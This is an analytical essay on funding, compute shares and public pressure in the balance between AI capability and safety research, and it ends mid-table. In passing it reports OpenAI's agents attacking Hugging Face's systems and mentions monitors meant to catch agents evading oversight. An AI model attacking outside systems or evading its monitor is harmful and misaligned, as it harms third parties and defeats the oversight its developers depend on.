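# How Public Opinion and Funding Shape the Balance Between AI Capability Work and Safety Research

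## The two kinds of research and why their balance matters

Capability research is work to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Safety research is work on understanding, testing and controlling advanced AI systems. Much of both happens at a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The two kinds of research draw on the same pool of researchers, money and compute (the computing power used to train, study and run AI models).

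The balance matters mainly because safety knowledge helps most if it exists before the systems it concerns. If a company can build a system that nobody yet knows how to inspect or restrain, a good method found three years later may come too late. This is why people are interested in the relative pace of safety and capability research, and in whether funders or the public can change it.

### What the work looks like

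The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes three ways a frontier developer uses its chips. It runs existing models for customers, to answer questions or write code. It trains stronger models and tries out better methods for building them, which is capability research. It also works on making those models less likely to cause harm. A chip doing one of these jobs can't do the others at the same time.

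Changing a coding model's training so that it finishes programming jobs it used to abandon is capability research, while building a monitor for AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) is safety research. Anthropic runs such a monitor over its own research and engineering agents, and in August 2026 the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical safety work. Monitoring agents came out near the top, though only nine people rated it.

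Some projects are both safety and capability research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine copies of an agent an open-ended safety problem and left them to propose hypotheses, run experiments and share findings on a common forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents recovered 97 percent of the performance gap on the task, over 800 cumulative hours and for roughly $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a week. (The agents had far more working hours, so the comparison isn't like for like.) Agents that can run a safety project from start to finish could presumably run a capability project too. An advance in capabilities that results from safety research, or the reverse, is called a spillover.

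The meaning of "safety" is disputed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies now use the word for steering models towards intended goals and for testing what models can do, and that this displaces older safety engineering, in which engineers assess a particular system in a particular use. A company that counts every capability test as safety work will report a larger safety share (the fraction of a stated total that goes to safety research) than a company with the same budget and a stricter definition.

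### Pace, direction and a widening gap

Proposals to change AI development can target its pace, meaning how fast it goes, or its direction, meaning which kinds of work or system people pursue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for a change of pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants companies to improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) is mostly about direction. It proposes an international body that would restrict today's way of training large, opaque models and develop provably safe designs instead, though it concedes that such research could be slow. Proposals often combine the two. IFP, a US think tank, would define "pacing" as shifting compute and talent from risky automated AI research to safety work or wider use of AI once that research crosses a danger threshold.

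Growth rates can mislead here. Gan's reference case gives 50 percent of a developer's compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, with total compute doubling every six months. If the shares never change, safety compute doubles every six months too, which sounds like progress, although nobody has changed a priority. Now suppose that safety does better than that and triples every six months while capability compute doubles. Starting from 100 units in total:

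| Month | Capability research | Safety research | Gap | Safety units per 100 of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10 |
| 6 | 100 | 15 | 85 | 15 |
| 12 | 200 | 45 | 155 | 23 |
| 18 | 400 | 135 | 265 | 34 |

Safety compute triples every six months while capability compute doubles, but the gap between them still becomes almost six times as wide over 18 months. At these rates, safety would need nearly three years to catch up. Gan's scenario, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, lasts 18 months at full speed.

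Whether to track the ratio of safety to capability research or the progress of safety research itself depends on what one thinks safety research is for. If every stronger model brings new problems roughly in proportion to its abilities, the ratio matters most. If people need a fairly fixed body of knowledge before a certain kind of system exists, how much they have learned by then matters more, and a developer could improve its ratio and still not learn enough in time.

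Compute is also only an input. In Gan's model, capability F advances at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

where K is total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is the research productivity of a model at level F. Gan's baseline sets ε at one half. Halving the capability share then cuts the pace to 1/√2 of what it was, a slowdown of only 29 percent. So a large shift of resources may produce a fairly modest change of pace.

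### Differential technological development

The idea of deliberately tilting the balance is older than today's AI companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it differential technological development in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He thought bans were weak because, in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, someone will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential. With something like a self-replicating weapon, a single breach of a ban could be the end of humanity. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order, so he argued that they should try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", especially technologies that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying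 biological weapons.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes "turning funding spigots on or off" as a way to affect when a technology appears and who develops it. *Differential technological development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the passage.

In 2002, though, Bostrom listed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies worth developing early, because it could help with other dangers, especially nanotechnology. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people would class it that way now, and wonders how much such lists depend on which dangers people are discussing at the time. His worry is fair, since people have used the principle of differential technological development to argue both for speeding up AI and for slowing it down.

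The principle does not favour unlimited delay either. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that each further year of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) probably removes less risk than the year before, while other dangerous technologies keep adding risk. Past some point, another year of waiting adds more risk than it removes.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) goes further and argues for faster science in general. In its model, large organisations have the newest science and small ones, including would-be attackers, are T years behind. If science improves at a rate g per year, the ratio of safe to offensive capabilities is (s/o)(1+g)^T, where s and o are the rates at which science yields each kind. With a lag of 20 years, raising g from 2 to 4 percent increases that ratio by nearly half.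 Faster science still helps if AI gives small groups some, but not all, of the capabilities that only large ones used to have. But the argument assumes that attackers lag, so it doesn't apply if the danger comes from the newest system while it is held by the organisation that built it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on protective technology alone, because defences would have to be good enough in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction. It acknowledges that they may avert some risks.

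### Objections and replies

Many critics doubt that anyone can sort research into dangerous and protective kinds. Nielsen draws examples from outside AI, such as a missile shield, which looks defensive but might make its owner more willing to strike first. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts that much of this applies to AI. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the group expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and companies to know far more about the mixture than a regulator could.

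The group proposes requiring companies to spend a minimum share of compute on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that counted capability work toward that share would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum would start at around 5 percent, low enough to be harmless even if all of it effectively went to capabilities, and rise to perhaps 25 percent if the rule worked. The group acknowledges that companies won't want to use their best production code in experiments they must publish, which could make the safety work less relevant. In its modelling, it assumes that a 25 percent minimum would produce capability spillovers worth another 5 percent of compute. That figure is a guess, but if it's close to right, safety and capability research overlap considerably while remaining distinct.

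Another objection is that safety researchers need capable models to study, since they can't learn much about how a model deceives its overseers from one too weak to try. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised access to frontier models, and the AI Futures Project argues that extra time is more valuable late in development, when the AIs themselves could help with alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's reply that current models are already "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and that even an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. I read this as a disagreement about when to slow down. The objection is a reason not to stop permanently at a low level of capability, but a much weaker reason not to go slowly later on.

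*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observes that rivals could close the gap if the leading developers put safety first, and that as training gets more efficient, more actors become able to build an uncontrollable model even if the leaders refuse to deploy one. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly said that a unilateral or badly coordinated slowdown could reduce overall safety if less cautious actors carried on, according to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*.

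The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have weaker algorithms to steal and weaker American models whose outputs they could use to train their own (distillation). This is plausible while Chinese developers are mainly followers, but less so the more they invent for themselves.

Gan's work suggests that a company could partly avoid the problem by taking the extra safety compute from customers. Capabilities would then arrive on the same dates as before, but customers would get less service. In the main scenario, cutting the value of customer services by 11.5 percent over the 18 months lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Gan stresses that these numbers rest on risk judgments and are not estimates of the real probability. The model also assumes that selling less doesn't slow the growth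 of compute, but a real company with lower sales may have less to spend on chips the next year.

### How money and opinion could reach the work

The commentator Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that emerging technologies develop towards whatever makes money, and that regulation changes which uses are profitable. Research grants are the simplest example of funding shaping research, since a government or a philanthropist pays for safety work that companies would not fund. Within companies, executives decide how to split researchers and chips between capability and safety work. Law can force that choice or attach conditions to it. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* names California, New York and Illinois as states whose frontier AI measures share common requirements.

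Public opinion can also have an effect without a new law. Staff can threaten to leave, and customers can take their business elsewhere. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Residents can oppose the local permits that data centres need. Defence ministries can influence military AI by deciding what to buy and what tests suppliers must pass.

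These routes affect different things. A grant for safety research changes the direction of research but may not slow capability work. If a company is refused a permit, it may slow down without moving any researchers into safety. Pressure can also change what is profitable. Nielsen suggests that opponents of nuclear power made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to develop that nobody developed them, even without a direct ban. He offers this as a plausible example, without claiming to have proved it.

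### When to credit public pressure

A decision that follows public pressure may have other causes. One test is whether the pressure came early enough for people to act on it. A company that cancels a large project two days after a protest had probably been considering the cancellation for longer. Another test is what reasons the decision-makers gave, preferably in private or when giving them could hurt their own interests, since executives may credit the public to look responsive or deny its influence to look independent. The hardest test is what would probably have happened without the pressure. Evidence for this includes plans that predate the pressure, the behaviour of similar companies or governments that faced less of it, and other events that could explain the decision.

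Amodei's September 2026 essay is a good test case for the influence of public opinion. It appeared days after an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Shirin Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that his departure helped drive a rise in public anxiety. The essay's timing is therefore consistent with a response to public pressure.

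Amodei's stated reasons were the growing use of AI to build its own successors and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, not public pressure. Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, a commercial reason that Amodei had less cause to mention. OpenAI had already paused some training after it discovered the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that an incident can lead a frontier developer to act even without a public outcry. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the alarm over Coxon's resignation had made people more receptive to the essay. That claim is more modest and more believable than the claim that the public made Amodei change his mind.

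## Money for safety research and money for capabilities

Nobody publishes a total for global spending on either AI capability research or AI safety research. The available figures cover related amounts, such as technology companies' spending on buildings and chips, investment in AI companies, and grants from donors. Each figure needs some adjustment before it is much use for comparing the two kinds of research.

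### Spending on capabilities

The largest figure is the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The Financial Times calculated that the four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025 and, as of spring 2026, planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. Later estimates are close to that plan. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' guidance at the end of October and gets $720–740 billion for 2026, of which they had already spent over $515 billion. A later Financial Times count also reaches $740 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

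Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Google's capital expenditure for 2025 as more than $150 billion, which looks wrong. At the end of October 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, was forecasting $91–93 billion for the year, according to Fortune's *Meta revenue soars but so do AI expenses* (2025). With only two months of the year left, that forecast is unlikely to have been wrong by about $60 billion.

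Much of this money has little to do with capability research. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital expenditure, so about a third went to the rest of Amazon. The cloud companies also rent their machines to customers, many of whom want to run existing models or ordinary software. The assets last, however, so one year's capital expenditure buys research capacity for many later years. Google told investors that its servers have useful lives of six years and its data centres seven to 40, whereas a research grant usually pays for at most a few years of work.

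The accounts of AI developers are more informative, because they separate research from serving customers. Stanford HAI reproduces estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, of what two developers spent on compute in 2025. OpenAI spent about $8.3 billion on research and development and $8 billion on running models for users, while Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development and $2.7 billion on running models. Research and development took about 51% of this spending at OpenAI and 60% at Anthropic.

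Anthropic now puts a larger share of its compute into research than Gan's reference case does, which gives customers 45 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion, or 27 percent, went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, about five times as much as a year earlier. That figure includes whatever compute Anthropic's safety researchers used. Anthropic says that it can't get enough compute to meet customer demand, so the customer share might be higher if chips were easier to buy.

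Investment totals are only a rough measure of spending on AI capabilities. Stanford HAI puts private investment in AI companies at $344.7 billion in 2025, more than double the year before. Its figure for total corporate investment, which also includes mergers, minority stakes and public share offerings, is $581.7 billion. But the money companies raise can go unspent for years. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. The totals also include companies that merely use AI to sell something else, and they omit most state money in China, where government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

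Adding investment to capital expenditure can count the same money twice. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion for compute over the coming years. If an investor gives Anthropic a dollar and Anthropic pays it to Google, which spends it on a data centre, that dollar appears in both totals.

### Spending on safety

A few philanthropic funders provide most of the outside money for safety research. The biggest by far is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises other wealthy donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

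The table shows these funders' AI safety funding, based on public information from the summer of 2026. They report in different ways, so the sources for the 2026 figures range from formal announcements to job advertisements.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) | Basis for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Rough forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | First half of the year, doubled |
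| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Guess from $130 million of grants so far and a $1 billion plan for all causes |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Middle of an announced range |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | New fund's plan |
| Four smaller funders | 19 | 10 | Figures for two of the four |
| **Total** | **554** | **1,780** | |

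The totals include some money that does not go to safety research and leave out some that does. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety, and Macroscopic also funds work on the welfare of AI systems. The $400 million for Coefficient includes only grants it has made public.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group founded in 2022, secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It planned to grow from 15 technical researchers to more than 30 within a year and start a technical governance team. Some of the money would go to training people and bringing them together, with support for at least 20 fellows annually and three workshops a year instead of two.

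Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. The Centre for Effective Altruism put all AI safety spending at about $9 million in 2017, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put it between $10 million and $50 million. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023. These figures are based on different definitions of safety, so a precise growth rate would be meaningless, but philanthropic funding in 2025 was probably more than ten times what it was at the start of the decade.

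Governments spend less on safety research than one might expect. In April 2023 the UK announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and does its own research. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, with £15 million from a coalition that included public bodies, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences. In the United States, Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million.

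These sums cover different periods, and some include private money, so adding them up would be misleading. For a sense of scale, one year of Coefficient's public grants is more than three times the UK's founding commitment.

Venture capital also pays for some safety work. Conjecture, a London company founded to work on alignment, had raised $25 million by 2024. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, raised $50 million in April 2025, and Irregular, which tests how models behave in cyberattacks, raised $80 million that September. Investors expect such companies to sell products, which probably favours work that customers will pay for over more speculative research. No total for safety is available, because Stanford HAI's closest category, at $143.2 billion, combines governance with infrastructure, models and research.

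### Working out one ratio

Only capital expenditure and philanthropic grants have comparable figures for both years. For 2026, the table below uses the midpoint of Fitzgerald's range.

| | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, four companies | $410 billion | $730 billion |
| Philanthropic safety funding | $0.55 billion | $1.78 billion |
| Difference | $409 billion | $728 billion |
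| Capital expenditure per dollar of safety funding | $740 | $410 |

Safety funding more than triples while capital expenditure rises by 78 percent, so the ratio of capital expenditure to safety funding falls from about 740 to 1 to about 410 to 1. The difference between the two still grows by $319 billion, roughly 180 times what the safety funders expect to give in 2026. Gan's example shows the same pattern, but the starting amounts here are far more lopsided.

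The narrowing doesn't depend much on Coefficient's rough $1 billion, the least reliable figure. If Coefficient gave only $400 million again, the ratio would be about 620 to 1, still lower than in 2025. The ratio falls below its 2025 level as long as all the funders together give at least about $1 billion in 2026.

Double-counting changes the total very little. Some funders give to one another. Coefficient has supported BlueDot Impact, which now makes its own grants, and Lightcone Commons gets its first money from Moskovitz and from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But leaving out Lightcone Commons and the four smaller funders entirely would lower the total by only about 3 percent in 2025 and 2 percent in 2026.

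The omissions are more serious. Adding a generous guess of $200 million for government funding would lower the 2025 ratio to about 540 to 1. Counting safety work inside companies could change it far more. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $23 billion on compute in 2025. If 5 percent of that went to safety research, as in Gan's reference case, that would be nearly $1.2 billion, or twice what all the philanthropists gave. This figure is only an illustration, because neither company's compute accounts separate safety from other research.

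Changing the measure of capability spending affects the ratio even more. OpenAI and Anthropic spent $12.4 billion on research compute in 2025, about 22 times philanthropic safety funding, which is a much smaller gap than the one based on capital expenditure. This comparison leaves out salaries and every other developer, and it counts the two companies' own safety research as capability research. But it comes closer to comparing research with research, so it is probably the better starting point for estimating how outnumbered safety researchers are. Capital expenditure is a better measure of the whole industry's resources.

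People often repeat a much higher ratio, 10,000 to 1. Given capital expenditure in 2025, that ratio would imply $41 million for safety, about a tenth of what Coefficient alone gave that year. Dividing 2025's capital expenditure by the $46 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2023 yields about 8,900 to 1, but this mixes two years and ignores every other funder. A very narrow definition of safety spending that counted only CAISI's $10 million would give 41,000 to 1. The claim can't be checked unless the person making it names both totals and the year. For all philanthropic funding in 2025, 10,000 to 1 is too high by a factor of more than ten.

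### Whether pressure moved the money

Public alarm about AI rose in the late summer of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, but capital expenditure plans hardly changed. Fitzgerald put the year's total at $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late with capacity, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's results.

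One quarter is too short for a fair test, though. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and other companies presumably plan on a similar schedule, so a change of plans in September 2026 would mostly affect spending in late 2027 or 2028. For 2027, however, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a combined $1 trillion, barring some serious pacing of the market.

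Safety funding is expected to grow by about $1.2 billion in 2026. Coefficient accounts for nearly half of the increase, Longview for about a quarter and the OpenAI Foundation for a fifth. Greater concern about AI may have influenced all three, or their donors. But the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing for AI safety in 2025, has since become one of the three largest funders because it owns part of a company whose value has soared. The growth of AI fortunes is enough to explain that change without public opinion.

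### Safety money and AI shares

Coefficient provided 72 percent of the philanthropic total in 2025. Its share is expected to fall to 56 percent in 2026, but Coefficient, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation together are expected to provide 90 percent. A change of plans at one of these funders can therefore affect the whole field.

The funders also have a financial interest in the companies whose products they are trying to make safe. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its $124 million funding round, and that Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic, had taken part. Macroscopic and the three organizations the other investors back, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences, gave about 86 percent of philanthropic safety funding in 2025. This doesn't show whether they sell Anthropic shares to pay for grants,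 or how many shares they still have. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, Schmidt at Google and Tallinn at Skype. But Facebook and Google are now large AI developers too, so much of the wealth behind safety research depends on how stock market investors value AI.

Anthropic's shares could soon matter more than any existing fund. The company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. In October 2026, the pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Four weeks later, after Anthropic had gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the pledge was worth $112 billion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The increase came entirely from the higher share price and was around 18 times what all the safety funders expect to give in 2026.

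Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at that valuation, and it matches employees' donations at up to three to one. No one knows how much of this money will reach safety research. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes global health and animal welfare charities that hope to receive some of it. If a tenth of the founders' pledge went to AI safety over ten years, it would provide about $1.1 billion a year, nearly two thirds of the 2026 total. If the share price fell by half before the founders sold, it would provide $0.56 billion a year.

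There is a reasonable case for relying on this money. No other source is nearly as large, and government budgets would have to grow many times over to replace it. Many of the donors know the subject well and already believe it matters. KSL quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks the sense of "extreme peril" around AI wealth should make its owners give with more urgency than earlier tycoons. The link to share prices also helps if AI companies become more valuable because their systems are becoming more powerful, since safety funding then grows at about the time people need more of it.

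But valuations can also fall for reasons that don't make anyone safer. If investors decided that data centres would never pay for themselves, the models would remain as capable as before, and companies might cut safety staff to save money just when donors had less to give. According to Finance.ua, the four largest spenders on data centres lost nearly $900 billion of market value after reporting their third-quarter results in 2026, largely because investors disliked the cost of AI.

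Safety research has already lost a major funder in this way. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the funding round that Anthropic announced in 2022. In February of that year he also launched the FTX Future Fund, which had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects by August. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund closed, and many recipients of its later grants had to return the money.

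A pledge is also a much weaker commitment than a contract. Anthropic describes its founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable, but most of its orders for compute are binding. Tom's Hardware lists agreements with Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the data centre company Nscale worth about $475 billion, which Anthropic can leave only in limited cases, such as a supplier's failure to deliver. If money became scarce, the founders could keep their shares, but the company would still owe its suppliers.

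Funders whose wealth depends on AI companies also have a conflict of interest, because they have a reason to prefer safety research that makes products more reliable over work that might slow sales. This conflict is strongest when the donor also runs the company. Anthropic's founders will have 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters put to shareholders, although a separate trust can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). A researcher who hopes for a grant from the founders might hesitate to publish an argument for halting Anthropic's next model, even if no founder objected.

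Tallinn's example shows that owning shares in an AI company needn't determine what a donor supports. He led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, yet his stated priorities for grants include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches, several of which would presumably reduce the value of his investment. But hundreds of newly rich employees may not all be as willing to act against their own interests.

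Many research groups seek several funders to protect themselves. FAR.AI, which names five principal supporters, argues that this helps it stay independent and survive changes in the funding climate. The backers of three of those supporters, Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all invested in Anthropic. A fourth is a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Having five funders therefore protects FAR.AI much less against a collapse in AI shares than against one funder losing interest.

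Donors can do more than researchers to protect safety grants from a crash in AI company shares. Those who sell early and put the cash into a foundation give up later gains, but a crash can no longer wipe out the grants, and the foundation no longer profits when the company does. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

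## What AI companies devote to safety internally

Philanthropic grants don't include the safety research that AI companies pay for themselves. The most detailed public figure for that research comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. In a sample week, about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

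### How Anthropic measured its safety share

The sample week ran from July 13 to July 20, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The 6 percent is a share of R&D compute only, so it excludes compute used to serve customers. When research advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted its compute as capability work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the models that screen for misuse. Both choices lower the figure, which Anthropic calls conservative.

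The way mixed work is counted could change the safety share a lot. Suppose that out of 100 units of research compute, 6 were clearly for safety, 84 clearly for capabilities and 10 for both. Anthropic's rule would give a safety share of 6 percent. Splitting the mixed work evenly would give 11 percent, and counting all of it as safety would give 16 percent.

It is less clear how Anthropic sorted individual computing jobs. For the compute figure, IT之家 reports no procedure like the one it describes for another figure in the same post, the 26 percent of R&D work that Claude "leads". For that 26 percent figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were.

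One week is also a short sample, because large training runs start and stop. If a new training run doubled capability compute while safety researchers kept using the same number of chips, the safety share would fall from 6 percent to about 3 percent.

One advantage of choosing a week in July is that it came before Coxon's resignation and the public alarm of September, so neither can have influenced the 6 percent. A later measurement under the same rules would give a before-and-after comparison, although a rise in the safety share could come from the end of a training run rather than from public pressure. The decision to publish looks more like a response to the debate. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as wanting to narrow the gap between what the public and the frontier labs know "as the world considers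 pacing the frontier".

### The disputed 12 percent

Anthropic also reported a figure of 12 percent, which news outlets interpret differently. Soni, Mint, IT之家 and Business Today describe it as the safety share of compute within AI-driven R&D, the research that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all R&D compute that went to AI-driven research, which would not be a measure of safety work. Ghaffary writes that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

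The first reading is probably right, since four accounts agree on it and Ghaffary also treats the 12 percent as a safety figure. The EconoTimes version isn't absurd, though, because it mentions that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. A company would have to measure that share before limiting it.

If the first reading is correct, AI-driven research used at most half of Anthropic's R&D compute, because 12 percent of any larger share would exceed the company's total safety compute. If AI-driven research used a quarter of the R&D compute, for example, only 4 percent of the compute for the remaining research would have gone to safety. On either reading, 12 percent is not Anthropic's overall safety share.

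### What the prospectus adds

The compute costs in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus allow a rough dollar estimate of the 6 percent. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. Six percent of that is about $360 million, or 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute spending. The philanthropic safety funders expect to give about $890 million every six months on average in 2026, so Anthropic's spending on safety compute would equal about two fifths of their giving, not counting salaries.

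This is an approximation, because the sample week came just after the half-year ended and internal use probably includes some work that isn't AI research.

Gan's reference case assumes 10 units of safety compute for every 100 of capability compute, which now looks a little high. Anthropic's 6 percent equals about 6.4 units per 100, though counting more mixed work as safety could close the gap.

The prospectus also provides evidence of what safety research competes with. In a passage that Gan quotes, the company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", and demand for it has usually exceeded supply. When safety researchers use a chip, Anthropic therefore gives up either revenue or progress on its next model. The pool may be less flexible over longer periods, since the prospectus warns that if the company's needs change, its leased or dedicated equipment could suit them poorly.

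Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his account, the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down on its own.

Soft language about safety is weak evidence of what Anthropic does, because a company selling shares has an obvious reason not to dwell on spending that reduces profit. The claim that Anthropic must automate its own research to survive is more informative. If executives believe it, they would see moving a large amount of compute into safety research as a threat to the business.

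### OpenAI's pledge and the one-third proposal

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date to aligning superintelligence over four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the new Superalignment team responsible for the work.

OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounds because the 20 percent applied only to the compute it had secured by 2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be 1.25 percent of its compute four years later. The pledge also didn't specify how much the team would get each year, so OpenAI could provide little in the first year and still claim to be on course.

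OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when Sutskever and Leike both left. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The report is fairly credible because Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, though the anonymous former colleagues may have had grievances. The promise was evidently easy to abandon because it was voluntary and OpenAI published no accounts of the team's compute.

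In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors asked for safety and ethical use to receive at least a third of what is spent on AI R&D, according to Gan. Anthropic's 6 percent is far below that, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. A budget includes salaries as well as compute, and "ethical use" could cover work on discrimination or privacy, for example, that Anthropic may not count as safety research.

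If the one-third share applied only to compute, Anthropic would have spent about $2 billion of its $5.93 billion on safety in half a year, instead of $360 million. This might slow capability research less than the figures suggest. In Gan's baseline, a company with fixed research compute that raised its safety share from 6 percent to a third would slow its capability progress by about 16 percent, because halving capability compute doesn't halve the pace.

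### Why compute, money and staff give different answers

Anthropic warns that the share of its compute that goes to safety doesn't measure its whole safety effort. Some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, as Business Today notes, and most of it needs far less compute than training a frontier model. For example, a researcher could spend a month working out how an AI system might evade its monitor and use very little compute.

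A hypothetical company shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose it spends $10 billion on research compute and employs 2,000 researchers at $1 million each, 400 of whom work on safety:

| | Compute | Researchers | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
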